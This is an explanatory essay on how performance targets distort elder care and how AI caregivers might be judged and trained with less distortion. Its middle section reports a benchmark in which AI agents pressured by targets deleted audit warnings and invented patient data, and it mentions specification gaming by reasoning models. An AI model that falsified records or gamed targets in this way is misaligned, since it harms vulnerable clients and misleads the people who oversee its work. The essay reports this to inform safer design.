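An AI should be compared with a real care worker on a busy day. In the human services described so far, human discretion made the targets more harmful, because homes cut their lifestyle staff to reach minutes targets and nurses who feared falls told patients to stay in bed.

Hurry does damage even when nobody is gaming a target. *'You can't just put somebody in a situation with no armour'*, a study of English-speaking homecare workers, describes an observed visit in which a worker called Amy washed a client called Beth. The agency rang to ask Amy to cover a shift, and she went on washing Beth's private areas while she talked. Beth said nothing. A client with dementia in the same study complained about carers who were due at 10 in the morning and came at 11 at night. A machine that stayed in the house would not arrive late or get calls about other shifts.

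An AI carer's time might be cheap. At its price of nearly $30,000, the Stretch robot in New Hampshire costs about $16 a day over five years, before repairs and electricity, whether it helps for ten minutes a day or two hours. An extra half hour of a care worker's time costs more than £6 in wages alone at the National Living Wage, and the next client has to wait. A robot that could help a woman dress, and had nobody else to help, could let her take 40 minutes over her buttons at almost no extra cost. That would remove much of the pressure behind rushed care.

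No published study seems to have tested this, and any time saved depends on how providers use the machine. A robot that several clients share has other people waiting, just as Amy does. A device that can't wash or lift anyone still leaves those jobs to hurried workers, and a council might treat its hours of conversation as a reason to pay for fewer human visits. Extra time can also do harm when the target itself is bad. A device can ask a client about a tablet twenty times, whereas a worker may give up after three because she has to leave.

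### Do models resist harmful targets?

General-purpose models learn from a wide range of human writing, and their developers train them to be honest and avoid harm. They might therefore object to a target that a simple reward-maximising program would pursue without limit. The most relevant test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), puts models in 40 workplace scenarios that pressure them to meet a performance target, and records whether they break ethical, legal or safety rules to do so.

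The rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 then-current models and nine predecessors. Most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Some deleted audit warnings, and some invented patient data. Newer versions were not consistently better than older ones. The 0.0% result is encouraging because it shows that a model can withstand this kind of pressure, but a care provider can't assume that the model it buys will do so. The figures don't show that models are worse than people, since that would require knowing how often employees break the rules in the same situations.

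There seems to be no such test for home care, where a harmful target is harder to recognise. Inventing patient data is obviously wrong, but "reduce falls" sounds like something any decent carer would want. A model might refuse to tie a woman to her chair but still kindly discourage her whenever she tried to get up.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that letting a model abandon a task it can't do properly substantially reduces gaming but does not end it. In a client's home, abandoning the task would usually mean calling a care worker, so this option helps only if one is available.

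### What decides between them

Nobody appears to have compared AI caregivers with human carers working to the same target. Researchers have observed how human carers use discretion, but almost all studies of over-optimisation by AI were done outside care, apart from Pan's simulated insulin patient. The comparison therefore depends on how people set up the AI.

The most important factor is how directly the metric enters training, as it is for falsified records. Months of training on a fall count could wear away the better habits a general-purpose model started with. Keeping the score out of training doesn't fully protect against this distortion, because a developer can also use the score to choose the model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which one change to a system's instructions raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The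 system had copied the expected wording and was no better at finding defects.

The effect also depends on who sets the target. A man with Parkinson's might tell a device to keep reminding him until he takes his levodopa. He has chosen that target and can change his mind. An insurer that sets an 80% adherence target for him has a financial interest of its own. A human carer works to her employer's targets too, but she can see his face when he says no. An AI may detect the same refusal, but it will act on it only if its training or instructions give the refusal some weight.

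A bad target does less damage when a person can overrule the system. Arkansas's fixed formula did serious harm because no visiting care worker could overrule it. An AI would probably distort care more than most human carers do if its developer trained it heavily on a care metric and no worker or client could overrule it. An AI that follows sensible instructions alongside a worker who is free to ignore it probably wouldn't, and might well be gentler than a worker who is running late.

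That freedom has to remain when visits are recorded. Emilia and Silje could overrule their plans only because nobody was timing them closely. An AI that logged every visit automatically would have recorded the extra half hour. City hall could have used that record to fund longer visits, or their manager could have used it to stop the longer visits.

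## Would people be safer if care were not measured?

Emilia could stay with a crying patient because nobody was timing her closely, but a worker who handles people roughly benefits from the same lack of monitoring. Most care happens in private, and the person receiving it may be unable to speak, or afraid of losing her help if she complains. If nobody counts anything, her family has only the provider's account of what happens.

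Lynette Couture was able to complain about her care in a nursing home's rehabilitation unit, where she stayed after a car crash shattered her leg. The New Bedford Light's *Half of all nursing homes in Massachusetts are understaffed* reports that, according to her journal, she asked for pain medicine three times between 9.40 and 10.40 one night and got it at 12.15. The news outlet checked federal staffing data and found that the home's nurse staffing was in the bottom 7% in the state when she arrived. The data don't prove that short staffing caused her wait, but they make her account much harder to dismiss as one patient's bad night.

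A man with advanced dementia could not have kept that journal, so the staffing count matters even more for him. Counts can also reveal changes that no single family would notice. According to Skilled Nursing News' *U.S. News Nursing Home Report* (2026), the share of American long-term residents with depressive symptoms rose from 10% to 13% in a year. That rise is a reason to investigate, though staff may just have become better at recognising depression.

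### Does care improve when somebody counts it?

Good evidence that staffing matters comes from Denmark, where a parental-leave scheme unexpectedly reduced the number of working nurses by 12%. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) estimates that this raised nursing-home mortality among people aged 85 and over by 13%. Because the leave scheme caused the shortage, rather than bad management, the homes that lost nurses were probably not just worse homes.

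Requiring more staff can also help. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied minimum hours of care in California and Ohio. The minimums raised nursing time per resident by 5% on average. Inspectors issued fewer citations for severe failings, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. Homes also shifted towards less qualified staff and cut workers whose hours didn't count towards the minimum, much as Australian homes did later. Residents still seem to have gained on the outcomes the study measured.

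Published ratings contain useful information despite the inflation that Han and colleagues suspected. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (Cornell and colleagues, 2019) compared patients who went to higher- or lower-rated American nursing homes partly because those homes were nearby. Those in higher-rated homes were less likely to die or return to hospital. Families and hospitals also act on the ratings. Werner and colleagues (2016) found that after Medicare introduced star ratings, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained over 6%.

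### English health targets

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines a much harsher system, which critics called "targets and terror". From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each NHS organisation in England between zero and three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Managers of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs.

Some of the results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some had managed only about 40%. Within a year of the target counting towards star ratings, even the worst service was reaching nearly 70% in time.

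Bevan and Hood also found a lot of gaming. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when patients came inside. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years.

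So part of the recorded improvement was false, and achieving the rest harmed some patients. But much of the improvement was probably real. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper and colleagues (2010) used differences between the countries of the UK to estimate the effect of the waiting-time targets, and found that waits fell in England without apparent damage to other aspects of care. That finding describes hospitals in general, and patients in Bristol were still harmed. Even so, if the government had abandoned the targets because of the gaming, many other people would have waited longer.

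### Minimum staffing in American nursing homes

In 2024 the US federal government tried to set a national minimum staffing level for nursing homes. The rule required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 from a registered nurse, and a registered nurse on site at all times. The government expected the rule to cost about $43 billion over ten years.

*Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), by the Senate Finance Committee's minority staff, cites a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would save 13,000 lives a year. American nursing homes have about 1.2 million residents, so that would be roughly one life a year for every 90 residents. The staff work for Democratic senators who supported the rule. The benefit would also depend on homes finding the nurses.

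The rule never took full effect. A federal judge in Texas struck down its main requirements in April 2025, Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and the Trump administration then repealed it. Clif Porter, who leads the largest association of nursing homes, told Skilled Nursing News that most homes run on "shoestring budgets". He opposes the staffing standard but still wants the government to reward homes for "the metrics that matter for residents".

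Massachusetts shows what can happen when a state sets two standards and enforces one. Since 2021, its nursing homes have had to provide 3.58 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.508 from registered nurses. According to The New Bedford Light, the state fines homes that miss the total but does nothing about those that miss the registered-nurse standard. The share of homes missing the total fell from about half at times in 2021 and 2022 to a third at the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share missing the registered-nurse standard rose from 23% to 32%.

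This fits the idea that a standard works only if somebody enforces it, but doesn't prove it. Registered nurses are hard to hire, and a quarter of their posts in the state's homes were vacant in 2024. The state partly attributes the improvement in total staffing to extra funding and an easier labour market.

Even the enforced standard can cost less to break than to meet. The state has collected an average of $11.6 million a year in penalties. If half of its 341 homes split that equally, each would pay about $68,000 a year. A home with 100 residents that is 5% short of the required total needs about 18 more hours of care a day, which would cost about $163,000 a year at an assumed $25 an hour.

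### The case for judgement

Writers on the ethics of care object that counting changes what carers pay attention to, even when every figure is accurate. The sociologist Timothy Diamond trained as a nursing assistant and worked in Chicago nursing homes for his book *Making Gray Gold* (1992). He learned that work he didn't chart was treated as if it hadn't happened. The charts had places for baths and blood pressure but none for comforting a frightened resident, so an assistant couldn't record the time she spent doing that.

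The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol is less hostile to numbers. In *The Logic of Care* (2008), she describes people with diabetes who measure their blood sugar and work out with their doctors and nurses what level they can manage in daily life. The reading helps them decide what to try next, and the target can change if it makes someone miserable. A fall count could work the same way if it led a worker to ask why a woman fell rather than keep her in her chair.

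Others would rather rely on skilled inspectors than collect more indicators. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared American inspectors, who had hundreds of specific rules, with Australian ones, who had 31 broad standards on matters such as privacy and a homelike environment. They found the Australians' ratings more consistent. No American inspector could check every rule, so each focused on different ones, while the Australians could discuss each standard with residents, staff and one another until they agreed.

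But judgement can also be inconsistent. In 2025, inspectors cited 22% of nursing homes in New Hampshire for failings in quality of care and 95% of those in Connecticut, according to *Percent of Certified Nursing Facilities with Top Ten Deficiencies* from KFF, an American health policy research group. Care in the two states surely doesn't differ that much. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers, says its members see inspectors cite failings differently even within a single state.

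Professional judgement can also be biased against particular people. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 222 white American medical students and trainee doctors. About half thought that at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and white people might be true, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted more of these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment for the Black patient. Comparing many patients' records might reveal a bias like this, which wouldn't be visible in one nurse's decision to withhold a painkiller.

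Inspectors also visit some homes infrequently. *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), a ProPublica database updated in August 2026, shows that 86% of homes in Alabama and 56% in Virginia had gone two years or more without a standard inspection. Complaints can bring an inspector sooner, but only if somebody is able to complain. Staffing data cover even homes that no inspector has visited. In Massachusetts, they showed 251 homes falling below the state's minimums since 2024, while inspectors issued only a few dozen citations for inadequate staffing.

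### Shorter inspections from September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Medicare began using metrics to decide which nursing homes need less inspection. CMS (2026) expected about 12% of homes to qualify for a shorter visit, which would free inspectors for homes where residents are at greater risk. Knapp (2026) reports in *Federal nursing home inspection changes raise concerns among advocates for residents* that the inspection budget has not grown since 2015, while complaint investigations have increased by more than 20%.

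Hall Render's *CMS Implements Nationwide Risk-Based Surveys For Higher-Performing Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026) lists the criteria. A home needs five stars overall, at least three for staffing and an inspection score no worse than its state's median. It must have no recent citation for actual harm, immediate jeopardy or substandard care. A home is also excluded if it has failed an audit of its staffing data or resident assessments, or if two or more older residents had a schizophrenia diagnosis added after admission. The audit and diagnosis conditions make some past ways of gaming the ratings harder.

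The shorter visit takes roughly half the time on site, with about a third as many inspectors, according to *Responding to Questions About CMS’s Risk-Based Surveys* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group LTCCC. Infection control is the only task inspectors must complete in every home. They check staffing levels, the kitchen and how staff give medicines only if they have a specific concern, and their instructions tell them not to review the home's history of abuse. If they find signs of abuse or actual harm, they must expand the inspection.

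The savings are modest. If "half the time" means half the total inspector hours, shorter visits to 12% of homes save 6% of the hours spent on standard inspections. If "half the time" means half as many days with a third of the inspection staff, the shorter visits save 10%.

Another advocacy group, the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care, searched federal data for abuse-related citations at the homes that qualified. It found that inspectors had cited 173 of the 1,699 homes at least once between April 2025 and July 2026 (Kauffman, 2026, *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status*).

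| Reason for citation | Homes | Share of the 1,699 |
|---|---|---|
| Any abuse-related failing | 173 | 10.2% |
| Failing to report alleged abuse | 100 | 5.9% |
| Failing to investigate it properly | 53 | 3.1% |
| Abuse or neglect itself | 42 | 2.5% |

Some homes appear in more than one row, and others had failings such as lacking a proper abuse policy. These homes could still qualify because the criteria exclude homes only for serious citations. Just 5% of all citations reach the level of actual harm or immediate jeopardy, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*.

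The figure of 173 shows that five stars and a good record don't guarantee safety. The criteria may still identify safer homes, but the analysis Kauffman describes gives no rate for other homes. National figures allow a rough comparison. KFF reports that 34% of all homes were cited in the broad category of abuse, neglect and exploitation in 2025, over three times the 10.2% among qualifying homes. For abuse or neglect itself, CMS's *National Citation Frequency Report 2025* (2025) gives 10.8%, compared with 2.5% among qualifying homes. The periods and definitions differ, but the gaps are large.

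They also exaggerate how well the criteria work. Homes qualify partly by having few citations, so they were bound to have fewer than average over a period that includes some of the same inspections. Citations also cover only the abuse that inspectors found. More than half of the 173 homes had failed to report an allegation, so abuse, like falls, is probably underreported.

CMS says a pilot in more than 100 homes produced findings comparable to those of full inspections. That is useful evidence about common problems but not about abuse. If 2.5% of the pilot homes would ordinarily have been cited for abuse or neglect, that is two or three homes in 100, too few to show whether shorter inspections miss such cases. A better test would include many more qualifying homes, choose at random which ones get the full inspection, and compare what the inspectors find.

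### Measuring, publishing and rewarding

Medicare measures these homes, publishes the results and rewards the best with a shorter inspection and a gold trophy on its website. Each step adds pressure. A home can use its own fall count to find which corridor needs better lighting. Once Medicare publishes the count, the home may attract fewer new residents after a bad month, so publication already works as a mild reward for a low count. The trophy gives owners another reason to care about the figures, as CMS intends, but inspectors have less chance to notice wrong figures during a shorter visit.

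Two measures had different effects at Stafford Hospital in England, where patients suffered appalling neglect in the late 2000s. High death rates, calculated by outside analysts, helped to prompt an official investigation, although the hospital at first blamed them on poor record-keeping. Without those figures, the neglect might have gone on longer. But the hospital was also under pressure to meet the four-hour emergency target, and a nurse, Helene Donnelly, said at the public inquiry that senior nurses had told staff to falsify waiting times.

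People receiving care would probably be less safe without measurement, but some measures do little until a reward or penalty depends on them. English ambulance services had an eight-minute target for years before star ratings made most of them take it seriously, and Massachusetts homes have drifted away from a standard that nobody enforces.

The developer of an AI caregiver can separate these steps more cleanly. It can log every fall and publish the total without using those data to train the system or choose between versions. The developer would still want a low total, but the system would not have learned to produce one.

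## How can an AI caregiver be judged with less distortion?

A developer who keeps the fall log out of training still needs some way to measure whether the assistant helps anyone, and a council still needs measures to decide whether to pay for it. Both can choose measures that are harder to distort and attach smaller consequences to the results. But no single remedy deals with all four Goodhart effects, and blocking one way of getting a misleading score can encourage another.

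### The American fall measure from 2027

Independent data address the adversarial effect and the kind of causal effect in which somebody changes the record instead of the care. A large test begins on 1 January 2027, when Medicare adds hospital records to its nursing-home measure of falls with major injury. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025) sets out the method, which looks back about a year and counts a long-stay resident if any of three searches succeeds:

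1. The home's assessment records both a fall and a major injury.
2. The assessment records a fall without a major injury, but a hospital or emergency department billed for treating one at about that time.
3. A hospital or emergency bill contains codes for both a major injury and a fall, whatever the home recorded.

RTI International tried this on 14,297 homes, using data from the 2024 financial year.

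| Searches included | Average rate | Homes with no such falls |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments only | 3.67% | 11.61% |
| Plus injuries found in bills | 4.17% | 8.72% |
| Plus falls found in bills | 9.36% | 1.48% |

About seven in eight of the homes with a clean record lose it under the new measure. This supports the inspector general's (OIG's) conclusion that low published rates probably reflected missing reports. But concealment and carelessness can't easily explain the whole increase. If homes had failed to report 27% of long-stay residents' serious falls, as the inspector general found, adding those falls would raise the rate from 3.67% to only about 5%. The new measure also counts emergency visits that didn't lead to admission and head injuries without loss of consciousness.

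Most of the increase comes from bills with a fall code. The 12 panellists in RTI International's *Standing Technical Expert Panel (TEP) for the Falls with Major Injury (FMI)* (2025) disagreed about using these codes, and half preferred to leave them out. Hospitals don't have to enter the codes, earn nothing for doing so and use them more in some states than in others. A home near a hospital that codes carefully could look more dangerous than an identical home elsewhere.

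Providers object to the timing as well. Jessie McGill told Skilled Nursing News that homes had little time to prepare, because the first scores may draw on assessments from April 2026 and bills from January 2026. She advised homes to tell the hospital clearly when an injury did not come from a fall. This is sensible, although a home could also use that conversation to discourage a correct fall code. Medicare is expected to publish the first results in October 2027.

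One advantage of the backdating is that a home can't change last winter's hospital bills. Manheim lists settling a metric's details afterwards as a strategy against gaming, along with secrecy, randomisation and using a range of measures. Homes did have some warning, since CMS's *Quality Measures* shows that the agency published the specification in November 2025, without a start date. Even so, it is hard to ask people to improve on a measure before they know its rules.

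The new measure does not adjust for how frail a home's residents are. According to RTI International's panel report, CMS prefers this because it regards serious falls as "never events", which should not happen. That view is hard to defend when a resident understands the risk and chooses to walk, and the lack of adjustment gives homes a reason to turn away people who are likely to fall.

Chance still has a large influence on the scores. RTI International split each home's residents randomly into halves and compared the two scores, which gave a reliability of 0.46, up from 0.34 for the old measure. So slightly less than half of the variation between homes reflects lasting differences, which may come from the residents as much as from the care. Shrinkage, which corrects for the winner's curse, would keep 46% of each home's distance from the average. A quarter of homes score below 6.0% and a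 quarter above 12.1%. After shrinkage, those two scores become about 7.8% and 10.6%, and the smaller gap is a much weaker reason to choose one home over the other.

RTI International also predicted that homes with fewer serious falls would have more nursing time, fewer hospital admissions and fewer emergency visits. Only the last prediction was right, and that correlation was tiny (0.15) and arose partly because the measure uses emergency records to find falls. Homes with more nursing time had slightly more falls (0.15), and those with more admissions had slightly fewer (−0.08). Better-staffed homes may help more people to walk, or take them to hospital more readily. But the results give little support for treating a low fall rate as a sign of good care.

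Home care's own version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Home Health Line. Abt Global's *Home Health* (2025) reports that, in tests, adding bills raised the average rate of serious falls from 1.05% to 2.37% and cut the share of agencies with none from 28.1% to 14.5%. This version passed its test more convincingly, because agencies with more serious falls also had more preventable hospital admissions, with a correlation of 0.30.

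Neither version addresses the extremal effect. A home that can no longer leave broken hips out of its figures has more reason to prevent them, but it can do so by keeping residents in their chairs as well as by running exercise classes. The same applies to an AI monitor when someone checks its fall log against ambulance and hospital records.

### Balancing measures

A balancing measure is a second figure that should get worse if someone improves the main one in a harmful way. It mainly addresses the extremal and causal effects. For falls, the obvious balancing measure is time spent walking. If a monitor halves a client's falls while her walking drops from 30 minutes a day to 10, her family can see that it did so by getting her to walk less.

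CMS's measures for long-stay residents already include three that pair well with a fall rate: the share whose ability to walk independently has worsened, the share who need more help with daily activities and the share in physical restraints. However, Skilled Nursing News reports that CMS will retire the restraint measure on the same day that the tougher fall measure begins. CMS dropped it from the star ratings in 2019 because so few homes still used restraints that it hardly distinguished between them. Restraint use is still worth tracking, even if it is little help in ranking homes, because the tougher fall measure will increase the pressure to prevent falls.

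How the developer combines the figures matters as much as which ones it collects. If it adds them into one score, a large enough drop in falls can outweigh a reduction in walking. It would be better to reject any version of the monitor that reduces walking by more than an agreed amount, however few falls it records. The number of falls per minute walked is also useful because it shows whether a client is becoming less steady, but a monitor could lower that ratio by encouraging only the steadiest people to walk.

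The adherence rate should be reported with refusals and side effects. Suppose a woman has 90 doses due in a month. She takes 75, refuses 9 after hearing what they are for, and skips 4 on her doctor's advice, leaving 2 that nobody can explain. Only 2% of her doses are unexplained, although her adherence rate of 83% looks like a problem. The 9 refusals may be the most useful entries, especially if she also reports dizziness after taking the same tablet. A device rewarded for few unexplained doses could record every missed dose as a refusal, so somebody should ask her about a few of the recorded refusals.

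Balancing measures are also proxies. In nursing homes, staff report how well residents walk, just as they report falls. Adding measures produces more false alarms. If a developer watches ten independent figures and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, at least one will look bad about 40% of the time. Little direct evidence shows that adding a balancing measure prevents distortion in care, though patients can be harmed without one, as follow-up patients were at Bristol Eye Hospital.

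### Audits, observers and personal goals

Random audits backed by fines address the adversarial effect by making false records less profitable. In the earlier example of a council that paid for recorded checks, the provider made a profit of £1 on an honest check and £3.95 on a false entry. Suppose the council investigates a random 5% of entries and detects every false one among them. A fine of more than £59 would make honest checks more profitable, because 5% of £59 is £2.95, the difference between the two profits.

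An auditor can detect a common problem by checking a modest sample of log entries. If 5% of entries are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The auditor should choose the sample after the log closes, so that neither the provider nor the AI can prepare. The main difficulty is finding evidence to check the entries against, especially when an entry describes a conversation.

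American regulators have used audits and independent data to counter invented schizophrenia diagnoses. Cantinieri reports that CMS began auditing the diagnoses in January 2023 and adjusting the ratings of homes that had recorded them wrongly. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updated MDS 3.0 Quality Measure User's Manual v18.0* reports that since January 2026 the antipsychotic measure has drawn on insurance claims as well as assessments. These steps make it riskier to invent a diagnosis and harder to omit a drug, but they do not show whether a resident who still takes an antipsychotic needs it.

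Direct observation, which ASCOT's researchers used in care homes, can reveal harms that nobody thought to count. An observer in a client's home might notice that she stops talking whenever the device speaks. But visits are expensive, invade her privacy and cover only a small part of the week. Care workers may also behave better during visits, as may an AI that can recognise them. The observer should therefore compare what happens during visits with what happens at other times.

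Personal goals bring the measure closer to what care is for, which reduces the room for all four effects. Goal attainment scaling, which the American researchers Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, gives each person her own five-point scale. For the woman who wants to reach her garden bench, it might run as follows:

| Score | Result after three months |
|---|---|
| −2 | She no longer goes outside |
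| −1 | She gets as far as the back door |
| 0 | She reaches the bench with a helper twice a week |
| +1 | She reaches it with a helper most days |
| +2 | She goes when she likes, in the way she prefers |

An ordinary fall count would not show the difference between the first row and the last. But the scale's quality depends on the conversation that produced it. A provider paid for goals met could steer her towards easy ones, and she may change her mind about the bench. Someone independent should therefore help her set the goal and ask later whether she still wants it.

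### Making less money depend on the score

Tying less money to a measure gives a provider less reason to game it, which reduces the adversarial effect and the causal effects that payment encourages. In American home health care, as Townson describes it, a nurse or therapist assesses each patient, and Medicare pays the agency for each 30-day period according to the patient's needs. The agency then decides how to divide that money between nursing, therapy and personal care. Medicare also adjusts the payment by up to 5% for performance.

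Suppose an agency receives $2 million a year from Medicare, and falls make up a tenth of the overall score that can raise or lower that payment by up to 5%. The fall measure could then raise or lower its income by about $10,000, which gives the agency little reason to hide a fall or to spend $50,000 on exercise classes. A full 5% cut could still be serious. Townson cites an average operating margin of 8.7% for British home care and supported living, before interest, tax and similar costs, and a 5% cut would remove more than half of it.

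Medicare first tested the scheme in nine states from 2016. It reported that agencies' quality scores improved by an average of 4.6% and that Medicare saved $141 million a year. The scores depend partly on assessments by the agencies' own staff. If staff describe a patient as worse than she is at the start, the agency may receive more money for her care and more credit for her recovery. The savings are more persuasive because agencies can't create them by changing an assessment.

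For England, Townson's paper proposes paying providers mainly for assessed need and planned capacity, in advance, with a modest adjustment for outcomes such as progress towards personal goals, wellbeing, safety and continuity. Missed care, complaints and hospital use would serve as balancing measures. The government would begin with "shadow" payments, calculating the adjustment without paying it, to find errors before they cost anyone money. Providers could appeal.

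The proposal would remove one reason to falsify contact minutes. If the provider had already been paid for the client's assessed needs, the log could again show whether half an hour is too long or too short for her. The provider also would not lose income if an AI caregiver helped her to need fewer visits.

The provider would also gain from doing too little. At Townson's estimated cost of £18.19 for a half-hour visit, skipping two visits a week would save almost £1,900 a year per client. A provider could say the AI had made those visits unnecessary, and might be right. Townson recognises this risk and proposes minimum standards, regular reviews and audits.

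No English area has yet tried the whole design. Be Caring, the closest example Townson gives, concentrates its work in neighbourhoods and pays care workers for their whole round. In Leeds, the share of paid time that workers spent with people rose from 64% to 84% between 2020 and 2024, and over 98% of people surveyed said they received dignity and respect. The figures are encouraging, but Townson gives no comparison group, and most of Be Caring's contracts still pay for each visit.

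### Limiting optimisation in training

A developer can also limit how hard it optimises. Against the regressional effect, it can run longer trials, shrink the scores and test the winner again on new clients. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a developer can be before the score stops distinguishing between the best candidates, if the errors follow a bell curve:

smallest useful share = e^(−1 ÷ (2 × v)), where v = variance of error ÷ variance of true quality

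When a developer chooses one version out of 100, v must be no more than about 0.11. If luck and quality vary equally in a one-month trial and each month's luck is independent, the developer needs a trial of a little over nine months. A longer trial would not correct the error from a faulty sensor if that error is the same every month.

Early stopping addresses the extremal effect. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the true reward eventually dropped in about a fifth of their simulated experiments. They treat the proxy and the goal as directions with an angle between them. As long as the developer knows the largest angle possible, it can stop before training might start to do harm:

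continue while: cosine of the angle between the latest change and the proxy > sine of the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal

In the earlier example of tasks, punctuality, conversation and the client's own abilities, the score counted only the first two, which puts it at 45° to the client's wellbeing. At the start, the client has 1 unit of each scored good and 7 of each unscored one, and training to improve the score moves almost straight along the proxy. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.99, which is above the sine of 45° (0.71), so training continues. When the client has 5 units of each good, the cosine has fallen to 0.71 and training stops. Her wellbeing is then 20, the highest it can be.

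The developer would have stopped too soon if it had guessed 60° and too late if it had guessed 30°. Her wellbeing would have been 19.3 in either case. The angle is hard to know because nobody can calculate it without an independent measure of wellbeing. A cautious guess also gives up real improvements.

Another way to limit the extremal effect is to keep the AI close to a version that people already trust. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the new version's behaviour departs from the old one's:

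training reward = score − penalty weight × divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved that penalizing an assistant's divergence from a trusted version can fail as a protection when errors have a heavy tail. Divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for the steps on a client's tracker, and a tracker left on a shaking washing machine records a million steps. The trusted version suggests putting it there on one day in a million. If a new version does so on one day in 1,000, its average rises by about 1,000 steps a day, but the divergence is only about 0.006. Suggesting a real walk on 60% of days instead of 50% would add more than three times as much divergence, so the penalty does little to discourage the trick. Counting no more than 5,000 steps a day works much better, because the trick then adds at most 5 steps to the average.

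Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the search for the best option with a random choice among good ones. The developer starts with a trusted range of actions, such as those of experienced care workers, and the AI picks at random from the top 10% by score. Any kind of harm can then be at most ten times as common as in the trusted range. If one in 1,000 of the workers' actions would injure someone, at most one in 100 of the AI's would. Choosing from the top 1% would raise that limit to one in ten.

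The firm with 100 versions could use the same idea. If one version has a bug worth 50 extra points, choosing the top scorer gives an expected true value of 0, while choosing at random from the top ten gives about 1.1. Without the bug, the random choice gives about 1.2 and the top scorer 1.8, so the firm gives up some quality to protect itself against such a bug. The method also keeps the faults of its starting point, so if experienced workers often tell people to sit down, the AI will too.

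Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address the extremal effect in "Inverse Reward Design" by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the developer wanted. They assume that developers choose a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in situations they haven't considered.

Suppose a developer tests a robot in homes where a helper always walks with the client, then rewards it for fewer falls. Several possible goals would fit the robot's behavior in those tests equally well. In a new home, where the robot can keep the client in her chair, those goals could lead it to act differently. The values below are invented.

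| What the developer may have wanted | Value of keeping her seated | Value of arranging a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer falls | 10 | 6 |
| Fewer falls for each walk | 0 | 7 |
| More safe walking | −8 | 8 |

A cautious robot compares the worst result of each choice, −8 and 6, and arranges a helper. It could also ask. In the researchers' simulations, this approach helped a robot avoid a dangerous type of ground that its designers had left out of the reward. But someone still has to put a goal like "more safe walking" on the list, and a robot that is too cautious may refuse to do anything useful in an unfamiliar home.

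### Rules that a score can't outweigh

Some behaviour should be impossible however much it would improve the figures. Suppose a developer gives a device one point for each dose taken and deducts five points for each lie. If one lie gets a woman to take ten more doses, the device still gains five points. A rule against lying removes that option, which prevents some of the ways the causal, extremal and adversarial effects can arise.

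Three rules matter most for an AI caregiver. It must accept a capable client's refusal, after telling her once about any serious risk. It must never restrain or deceive someone to improve a number. And the client, or a person acting properly on her behalf, must be able to overrule it at any time.

Developers shouldn't rely on the AI to enforce these rules on itself, since many models have broken clear rules to meet workplace targets. Separate software can limit the number of prompts and stop the AI from editing its own log. Developers can also build the AI without the ability to lock a door or turn off the television. Software can't recognise every misleading or coercive sentence, so people also need to listen to samples of what the AI says.

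A right to overrule the AI is also worth little if it is too hard to use. A care worker needs a simple way to switch the system off, enough time to take over, and an employer who won't penalize her for it. The person who reviews a refusal must also be free to agree with it. Otherwise, a nurse with an adherence target will press the client to take her tablet after the AI has stopped.

### A plan for one assistant

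An imaginary assistant for people who live at home has a speaker, a pill dispenser and motion sensors. It reminds people to take their medicines, encourages them to walk, finds a helper when they want one and calls for help after a fall. The following plan for judging it combines the remedies, and its numbers are a starting point for discussion.

| | Medicines | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded in training | A correct and clear reminder at the agreed time, whatever the client answers | A timely offer of a walk or a helper, whatever she answers |
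| Only watched | Doses taken, refused, stopped and unexplained; side effects; delays to urgent medicines | Falls, minutes walked, leg strength and hospital visits |
| Forbidden | Disguising a drug, lying about it or pressing her after an informed refusal | Blocking her way, moving her walking frame out of reach or repeating a warning until she sits |

Trained reviewers, including older people who receive care, score a random sample of the assistant's conversations, and these scores are used in the training reward. The reviewers don't see the adherence or fall figures, so those figures can't influence their scores. The developer limits how much reward one client or one day can contribute. It then compares ten versions of the assistant, removes any that break a rule, chooses at random among the best three and tests the chosen version on new clients.

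The council pays the provider mainly for each client's assessed needs. Up to 5% of the payment depends on progress towards goals that clients set with an independent interviewer, but in the first year the council calculates this part without applying it. Satisfaction, quality of life and visits from other people are also monitored, but they don't affect training or payment.

Before the assistant enters anyone's home, engineers test it by dropping a weighted dummy in front of its sensors, and actors test it by refusing tablets, changing their minds and pretending to be confused. A pharmacist lists each client's urgent medicines, such as levodopa or insulin. If a client doesn't respond to a reminder for one of these, the assistant calls a named person within 15 minutes. If the client refuses the medicine, the assistant stops asking and tells the nurse, as the client agreed at the start.

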